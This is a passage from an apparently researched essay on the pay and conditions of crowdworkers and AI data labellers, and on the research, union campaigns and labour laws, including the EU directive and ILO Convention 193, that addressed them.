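The best data on pay came from software that workers installed themselves. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), Kotaro Hara and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers. The median worker earned about USD 2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the federal minimum wage. The average requester paid over USD 11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more work. A researcher who paid well therefore helped their own workers but did little to change the market.

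The workers had chosen to install the software, so they may not have been typical. Still, the result is close to the two to three dollars an hour that Benson and colleagues found in their much smaller audit. The study was directly connected to Turkopticon's circle through Milland, a co-author, and Callison-Burch, whose Crowd-Workers extension supplied the data.

Other researchers studied how people made a living this way. In *Being A Turker*, Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues (2014) analysed public discussions on Turker Nation and showed how members worked out together which requesters and jobs were worth their time. Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, covered a wider range of platforms in their book *Ghost Work* (2019). They interviewed around 200 workers in the United States and India, and found that people were filling gaps in services that customers thought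 were automatic. Workers also relied on one another for help that the platforms did not provide. The book's argument is close to Irani and Silberman's but rests on separate fieldwork.

In a more recent study in Bangladesh, *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months observing training centres and interviewing 34 people. They present the study as an extension of *Ghost Work*. Many of the people they met saw online work as a prestigious technology job. But some clients banned workers from showing finished projects in their portfolios, or threatened legal action if they claimed credit, which made it harder to win better work. Some workers posed as Americans to attract clients. Only 15 of the 34 did data annotation, and many were designers or web developers, so the findings cover online freelancing more broadly.

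Julian Posada interviewed 38 data workers in Latin America, most of them Venezuelan, and studied web traffic and the instructions platforms gave workers. An excerpt from the resulting book, *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), follows a family who returned to Venezuela after losing their income in Colombia during the pandemic. Their 13-year-old son was the first to try the labelling site Hive, using an old school computer, and eventually earned 18 cents. His father made just over USD 2 on his first day.

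Soon the whole family was labelling images, and in December 2020 they earned USD 20 in one day. Then the best-paid tasks disappeared and rates fell. By summer 2021 the family was earning less on Hive than the USD 5 a week they needed to withdraw any money. Posada argues in the book that platforms profit from economic crises and from much older inequalities between countries. This work shares a subject with Turkopticon, but it draws heavily on Latin American critical thought and grew out of separate doctoral research.

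### What researchers owe workers

Academics were also requesters, and Silberman and Irani wrote guidelines for them with LaPlante and three academic researchers. *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, published the guidelines in 2018. In *Responsible research with crowds*, Silberman, Tomlinson and colleagues (2017) asked researchers to pay at least the minimum wage in the researcher's location, treat workers as they would colleagues, answer messages promptly and learn from workers' advice. They cited the Dynamo guidelines as evidence that workers themselves had asked for a minimum wage.

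The guidelines were partly an attempt to undo harm from an earlier survey. The survey, conducted in 2008 and 2009 by Silberman, Irani and others, had reported average earnings of under USD 2 an hour, and researchers had cited the figure to justify paying similar amounts. That supports Milland's warning about the press coverage. Silberman and his colleagues had already asked people to stop citing the survey, and the guidelines explained that reporting an average from old and possibly unrepresentative data did not mean endorsing that wage.

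Requesters paid by the task and could easily underestimate how long it would take, so they could pay less than the minimum wage without meaning to. Silberman and colleagues told researchers to make up any shortfall with bonuses, but researchers who could not use command-line tools had to pay bonuses on Mechanical Turk one at a time.

In 2022 a group at Georgia Tech proposed that researchers who used crowdwork to produce machine-learning data attach a cover sheet about their treatment of workers to each paper they published. The sheet would state the pay and how the researchers had set it, how many people they had rejected and why, and how workers could contact them. Researchers would generally have to explain a rejection rate above about 10%.

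Four data workers co-wrote the proposal, and the university employed them at USD 17.35 an hour with health cover. To prepare for the project, they tried three crowdwork sites, where some of their correct answers to a simple copying task were rejected with the message "nice work!" The cover sheet marks the items it took from the Dynamo campaign's guidelines. Turkopticon's experience persuaded the group to focus on requesters, because Amazon had never adopted the protections that workers wanted. But the cover sheet would have had little effect unless journals and conferences required it.

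Some members of the group then studied requesters. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 people who had hired crowdworkers for AI projects, 38 for research and 14 for commercial products. Most had only a vague idea of who did their tasks, and some called the workers "random" or "the general public". They talked about bad workers when the data was bad, but when it was good they talked about the data, and none ever described a worker as good.

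This is the most direct evidence for the argument that Irani and Silberman made in 2013. Rothschild and colleagues say they studied requesters because Turkopticon and Dynamo had met resistance from platforms. The study sampled only requesters in the United States, and students found many of them through their own contacts.

The requesters interviewed also set pay and judged quality loosely. Eleven based pay on the local minimum wage, while another eleven chose an amount that felt right or was arbitrary. Twelve made their own rough guess at how long a task would take, and only three ran a formal trial with workers. One team rejected work that people finished much faster than its own trials suggested. This rule can penalise experienced workers, since someone who has drawn boxes around objects all day will be quicker than a researcher who has tried it a few times.

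### Workers as researchers

The Data Workers' Inquiry supports data workers in researching their own workplaces. Kauffman joined the project in 2024 and helps run it, which links it directly to the worker-run Turkopticon. The research itself has other origins, including a questionnaire for workers that Karl Marx wrote in 1880. Nineteen workers in countries including Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Germany have taken part. They choose their questions, work with colleagues to answer them, and publish the results as reports, films or comics. Each spends two to four months on the research, and the project pays them for all their hours.

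This research covers much more than Turkopticon's reviews did. Alexis Chávez reported that paying some Mechanical Turk workers in Amazon gift cards made them more dependent on Amazon, especially in countries with unstable economies. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan documented psychological trauma and drug dependency among people in Nairobi who moderated content for Meta through subcontractors. Mophat Okinyi studied what happened to Kenyan workers after the labelling platform Remotasks shut down thousands of African accounts in March 2024.

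These studies can uncover problems that an outsider might not think to ask about, but they cannot show how common the problems are. Data Workers' Inquiry's *Methodology* requires participants to already belong to a union, works council, community or advocacy group, so people with no such support, who may be worse off, are missing. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless recommends the approach to other AI researchers. Kauffman is one of its seven authors.

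*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes a similar project with no apparent connection to Turkopticon. A content moderators' union and PersonalData.IO, a data-rights organisation, worked together for seven months. They agreed on how to divide the budget, pooled what members knew about the companies involved, and adjusted the pay brackets in their survey to match local salaries.

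Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) studied organising among better-paid technology workers in *The Future of Tech Labor*, interviewing 44 organisers from 28 workplaces in the United States. They found that unstable jobs and fragmented workplaces made organising difficult, and that organisers responded by building communities and raising political awareness. Three of the four authors had been heavily involved in union campaigns. The paper cites Turkopticon and Dynamo as tools for collective action, but most interviewees were full-time employees and only two worked for platform companies.

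### Did Mechanical Turk stand for everyone?

Mechanical Turk was unusually easy for academics to study because they could recruit workers by posting a task. Its prominence in research may have given a misleading picture of data work elsewhere. A content moderator in a Nairobi office has a supervisor and may spend all day looking at disturbing material, so research on approval rates is of little use to them. The Venezuelan family struggled mainly because platforms withdrew the best tasks and cut pay, which reviews of individual requesters could not have prevented. Kauffman, in *Dual Roles in the Data Workers' Inquiry Project*, acknowledges that data work in the United States is very different from data work in much of the world.

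One reply is that Mechanical Turk was never purely American. In surveys reported by Silberman, Irani and Ross, people in India made up 5% of respondents in November 2008 and 46% in February 2010, when Americans made up 39%. Almost a third of the Indian respondents said they always or sometimes needed the income for basic expenses, compared with about 13% of Americans. But these differences also show that a single average could be misleading, even for one site.

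The argument about invisibility does not depend on Mechanical Turk's particular rules. Bangladeshi workers whose clients stop them from claiming credit face much the same problem, even though they have no approval rates or HITs (Mechanical Turk's term for tasks). It is much harder to justify applying Mechanical Turk's pay figures, or remedies such as requester reviews, to other kinds of data work.

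### Who benefits from the research?

Academics could also build careers by describing workers' problems. Irani and Silberman won a prize for their paper on worker invisibility, and journalists treated them as the experts. Presenting at a computing conference usually required an accepted paper, and attending cost at least USD 500. Most HITs paid less than 50 cents, so a worker would typically have needed to complete more than a thousand to cover the fee.

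Irani and Silberman raised much of this criticism themselves and tried to share the benefits. Researchers pooled money to bring a worker from Toronto to a major conference in 2014, and workers later co-authored both the Dynamo paper and the 2018 guidelines. These were improvements, but academics still largely decided whom to invite. The Data Workers' Inquiry goes further by paying workers to choose the questions and publish under their own names.

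Giving workers control does not settle the kind of disagreements that slowed Dynamo. *Voices of Workers* (2022) cites Irani and Silberman on the same difficulty. In their 2008 survey, some workers asked for a union while others said they did not want one.

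## Trade union and government action on crowdwork

IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, began working on crowdwork issues in the mid-2010s without waiting for crowdworkers to agree on whether they wanted a union. It aimed to develop standards for crowdwork platforms, get them adopted nationally and recruit German platform workers. Turkopticon influenced this effort early on, and Silberman later worked on it.

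### From Turkopticon to IG Metall

Around 2013 Silberman gave the union a talk about Turkopticon, which he and Irani had built. He said it had drawn attention to Mechanical Turk's unfairness but had not persuaded Amazon to build its own ratings of requesters. When someone asked an Amazon executive why the site had none, she replied that "the community handles the problems". Silberman compared this to a Siemens factory where workers had to pay for machine repairs out of their wages.

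He called for workers, employers, programmers, unions and policymakers to build a fairer marketplace together. He also warned against simple solutions. Many American crowdworkers opposed a minimum wage because they feared it would mean less work, and he doubted that anyone could enforce one. In a 2013 interview published by IG Metall, one of Turkopticon's founders, evidently Silberman, hoped for a marketplace with co-determination, the German system that gives employees a formal say in running their company.

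Christiane Benner, a senior IG Metall official, included a German translation of the 2013 Turkopticon paper in *Crowdwork – zurück in die Zukunft?* ("Crowdwork: back to the future?"), a book she edited in 2014. Silberman thanked Benner and her colleague Vanessa Barth in his 2015 dissertation. He joined the union's existing crowdsourcing project that year and worked there until September 2020. Before he arrived, the union had already published the book, which set off Germany's public debate about platforms, and launched a review site.

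### Rating platforms instead of requesters

The Fair Crowd Work site let workers review whole platforms instead of individual requesters. Barth, Benner and colleagues launched it in 2015, and Silberman and Harmon (2017) say in *Rating Working Conditions in Digital Labor Platforms* that Turkopticon inspired it. Workers rated each platform's pay, tasks, communication, evaluation and technology out of five stars. Union lawyers separately checked each platform's terms of service.

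The first version had two of Turkopticon's faults. It could not confirm that reviewers had worked on a platform, and people disagreed about what the stars meant. It also attracted more interest from journalists, policymakers and other unions than from workers.

Silberman rebuilt the ratings with Ellie Harmon, a computing researcher working as an independent contractor. Harmon and Silberman, in *Rating Working Conditions on Digital Labor Platforms*, describe how they replaced open reviews with a 95-question survey in 2016 and 2017. They recruited workers through the platforms under review, which largely solved the problem of fake reviewers. The survey asked for specifics, such as what workers had earned that week and whether anyone took them seriously when they contested an evaluation. A published formula turned the answers into stars:

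Overall rating = (2 × pay + communication + evaluation + tasks + technology) ÷ 6

Pay counted double in the platform ratings because 600 German crowdworkers had told IG Metall in an earlier survey that it mattered most. A platform got half a star for pay if the median worker earned less than EUR 2.50 an hour, and needed a median of at least EUR 25 an hour for five stars.

Even with the double weighting, an overall score could hide low pay. A platform with median pay of EUR 6 an hour would get 1.5 stars for pay, but if it scored four on everything else, its overall rating would still be about three. The site showed the separate scores and the reasons for them, so readers could spot the problem there, but someone comparing only overall scores might miss it.

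Finding a fair sample was also difficult. Harmon and Silberman paid 10 euros or dollars for a survey that took 25 minutes on average. On Mechanical Turk, workers took every place within minutes, and the researchers suspected that most were professionals using software to find well-paid tasks. To reach other workers, they advertised a second round at USD 2 and then paid everyone a USD 8 bonus, which they explained in the task description. On the freelance site Upwork, they had to invite people one by one and got 23 respondents, nearly all of whom had earned at least USD 1,000 there. These samples could reveal serious problems on a platform, but they were a weak basis for ranking platforms whose ratings differed by half a star.

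Workers relied on Turkopticon daily but never on Fair Crowd Work, which had more effect on the companies it reviewed. According to Harmon and Silberman, several platform operators reviewed and changed their terms of service because of the union's ratings. They do not name the operators or describe the changes, so it is hard to tell how much workers gained. Harmon and Silberman also saw people cite the site in policy debates in Berlin, Brussels and Geneva.

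### The Frankfurt declaration and the code of conduct

In April 2016, staff from nine unions and worker organisations met in Frankfurt to discuss platform work. Silberman was lead author and coordinator of the resulting Frankfurt Paper on Platform-Based Work, often called the Frankfurt declaration. Its backers included unions from Germany, Austria, Denmark, Sweden and the United States. They called for platforms to obey existing laws, classify workers correctly and pay at least the minimum wage. They also wanted workers to have social protection, a way to settle disputes and the right to negotiate collective agreements.

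Unlike the declaration, which was a set of demands, the Crowdsourcing Code of Conduct contained promises from the platforms. Silberman and Harmon (2017), in *Trying to think about criteria for fair work on digital labor platforms*, say that German platforms started the code in 2015 and revised it with union input in late 2016. Berg, Furrer and colleagues (2018), in *Digital labour platforms*, instead credit IG Metall and the platforms with starting it together. Silberman is an author of both, but the first account is more specific.

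The code included fair pay, clear instructions and a proper process for approving work. In late 2017 the union, the platforms and the German crowdsourcing association set up an ombuds office, where workers could take disputes with platforms that had signed the code. Its panel had a neutral chair and equal numbers of labour and business members. The office's authority came from the platforms' agreement to take part, not from any law.

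Critics of voluntary codes object, largely correctly, that the codes bind only companies willing to sign, which are probably the ones that already treat workers best. A worker on Mechanical Turk could not use the German office because Amazon had not signed the code. A platform that signed also risked losing clients to cheaper competitors that had not. Even so, the code gave some crowdworkers an outside body to appeal to without waiting for legislation, which Turkopticon could not offer.

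### When can a client refuse to pay?

*Fifteen criteria for a fairer gig economy* (Silberman, 2017) turned the Frankfurt principles into more detailed rules. Silberman wrote the list while working at IG Metall, but it was not an official union position. Several of the criteria deal with rejection, the problem that led to Turkopticon.

Silberman did not insist on banning nonpayment, but a client who refused to pay would have to explain why the work was unusable and make a legally binding promise not to use it. The worker could appeal to a human employee of the platform, and then to a neutral third party whose decision would be final. Workers choosing tasks could see how often each client refused to pay. Platforms would not let clients use payment records to screen workers, so a rejection could no longer shut someone out of other jobs.

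These rules would have addressed most of the harm to the worker in the earlier example, who lost USD 4 and access to better work after 80 rejections. But paying a person to review such a small claim could easily cost more than the claim. The procedure makes more sense for a mass rejection, where one decision could cover everyone affected. A ruling on AI Insights' coding error in 2022, for example, could have settled thousands of complaints.

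The other criteria include human review of account suspensions, support for people doing psychologically harmful work, and a work record that workers could take elsewhere. They also call for pay of at least the minimum wage where the worker lives. This is a weaker demand than the one in the guidelines for academic researchers that Silberman also co-wrote, which used the minimum wage where the researcher is located. The difference could be very large for a worker in Venezuela with an American client.

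Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on their working conditions, is stricter about nonpayment. To earn its first point for fair pay, a platform must guarantee that clients cannot refuse to pay for completed work. Fairwork still expects a clear process for deciding when work is unsatisfactory, so the two approaches may differ less in practice than they appear to.

Fairwork (2025) assessed 16 online platforms, including Mechanical Turk, on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It found some notable improvements, but platforms in general still fell far short of basic standards. Its approach closely resembles Fair Crowd Work's, and the people involved knew of each other's work. Silberman wrote the fifteen criteria for a book co-edited by Mark Graham, who went on to direct Fairwork. In their slides at an Oxford meeting in October 2017, Silberman and Harmon mentioned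 plans for a "Fair Work Foundation" that would give platforms a label similar to fair trade. These links show that the projects were in contact, but not that Fairwork took its principles from Silberman.

### The International Labour Organization's surveys

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards, began surveying crowdworkers in 2015. In its first survey, 37% of workers on Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower said crowdwork was their main source of income. That challenged the common view that people did these tasks for extra spending money.

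The ILO published a larger study in 2018, with Harmon and Silberman among its five authors. It covered 3,500 workers in 75 countries on five platforms: Mechanical Turk, CrowdFlower, Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific. In 2017, workers earned an average of USD 4.43 per hour of paid work. For each paid hour, they spent another 20 minutes on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks. Counting that unpaid time, they earned an average of USD 3.31 an hour and a median of USD 2.16.

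The median is close to the USD 2 that Hara and colleagues calculated from Mechanical Turk's task records, although the ILO relied on workers' own reports and covered more platforms. Because the ILO posted its survey as a paid task, it may have overrepresented people who often take surveys. The agreement between such different methods makes it unlikely that either figure is badly wrong.

Berg and colleagues also recommended 18 principles for decent work on platforms, which did not bind any government or platform. Silberman's list had grown from 15 principles to 17 by October 2017, with additions on readable terms of service and the right to decline tasks. His co-authorship of the ILO report is the clearest documented route from Turkopticon to an international body's recommendations.

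### The European Union's directive

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gave the European Union's 27 member states until 2 December 2026 to write its protections into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) describe the main ones in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The law presumes that someone is an employee if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must explain how automated systems judge workers, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Platforms must also give workers a private channel for communicating and organising.

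Several of these protections would have helped Mechanical Turk's workers, especially those on suspensions and organising. But nearly all the cases Simet and Bacciarelli use to show why the law matters come from delivery and ride-hailing. An Italian court, for example, ruled that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully penalised riders who missed shifts because of illness or strikes. Dutch regulators fined Uber EUR 825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

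Silberman says he provided evidence and legislative proposals to EU institutions while at IG Metall, but this does not show that any clause of the directive came from him. The directive's provision for human review of suspensions resembles one of his fifteen criteria, but disputes over drivers' accounts are enough to explain it.

Only four EU countries met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. They were apparently Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with Haász's (2026) report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Germany had not published a draft by the start of December.

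The German debate had also moved far from crowdwork. In September 2026 the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the federal government for a bill requiring food-delivery platforms to employ couriers directly instead of using subcontractors (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Such a requirement, which Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support in *Employees without Employers*, would do little for people who label images at home.

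The directive covers online work. Linklaters' *The Platform Work Directive has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives data encoding and translation as examples. But crowdworkers may find it harder than couriers to benefit from the presumption of employment. On Mechanical Turk, requesters set the pay and decided whether to approve the work, so a similar platform could argue that its clients were in control. Workers could reply that the platform wrote the rules, kept their records and could close their accounts. National courts will have to decide how much control a platform must have for the presumption to apply.

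A more serious limit is that the directive applies only to work performed in the European Union, wherever the platform is based. It therefore covers a worker in Berlin who labels photos for an American platform, but not a worker in Caracas who does the same job for a German client. The directive may protect couriers much better than crowdworkers, because food has to be delivered where the customer is, while a client can easily send photos to workers elsewhere if European labour becomes more expensive.

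Harmon and Silberman had already recognised that even if the union's strategy succeeded completely in Germany, clients might send work abroad. They discussed a Swedish union proposal under which European law would secure platform workers' right to organise and leave the details to collective agreements. Unions could adapt such agreements to particular platforms, but most unions have national mandates and many lack the power to make a global company negotiate. Collective bargaining would therefore face much the same geographical limits as national law.

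### A global treaty

The ILO's Convention 193, on decent work in the platform economy, could reach further. Governments, employers and workers began negotiating it at the ILO's 2025 conference, and the 2026 conference adopted it on 12 June. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

The ILO's 2026 platform work convention covers online and in-person work by employees and self-employed workers. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, explains that the facts of a job, not the wording of a contract, should mainly determine employment status. The convention also provides for human review of automated decisions and limits companies' ability to choose the most favourable legal system. Workers can withdraw from an imminent and serious danger to their health,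 and De Stefano argues that this right should protect online workers exposed to harmful content.

How the convention would apply to rejected work is less clear. It defines payment as the amount due under national law, collective agreements or contracts. If a contract provides no payment for rejected work, a self-employed worker may still need national law to override it.

De Stefano advised the workers' side in the negotiations and prepared a draft convention at the request of the International Trade Union Confederation, so he is not a neutral observer. He and Janine Berg, who led the writing of the ILO's 2018 report, had helped write the Frankfurt declaration with Silberman. People from the same small network therefore worked on crowdwork and later on the treaty, but this does not prove that the declaration shaped the treaty's text.

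The convention binds only countries that ratify it. Bot Populi reports that the United States government voted against it and India's abstained. Those two countries had supplied most of Mechanical Turk's workers, so the treaty may take longest to take effect where crowdwork has been most common.

### Data workers in the United States

In September 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and other Democrats in the US Congress wrote to leading AI companies to ask about the conditions of the people who labelled their data, though the letter gave these workers no new rights.

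In 2025, the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Median pay was USD 15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or USD 22,620 over a full year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

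The hourly rate overstated workers' earnings because it left out unpaid waiting. About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone paid USD 15 an hour for 29 hours who also waited eight hours unpaid would earn about USD 11.76 an hour.

The survey was small, and a union campaigning on the issue may have reached more dissatisfied workers than satisfied ones. Unlike Turkers, many respondents worked for chains of contractors serving large technology companies, so they had an employer to bargain with, though not the company that used their work. The report's findings on unpaid time and workers' lack of control resemble those of earlier research on Mechanical Turk, but the report grew out of organising at Google's parent company and its contractors, not out of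 Turkopticon.

The Communications Workers of America called for data workers to be free to organise and bargain without fear of breaching non-disclosure agreements. Contractors' employees could face legal action under such agreements for describing their jobs.
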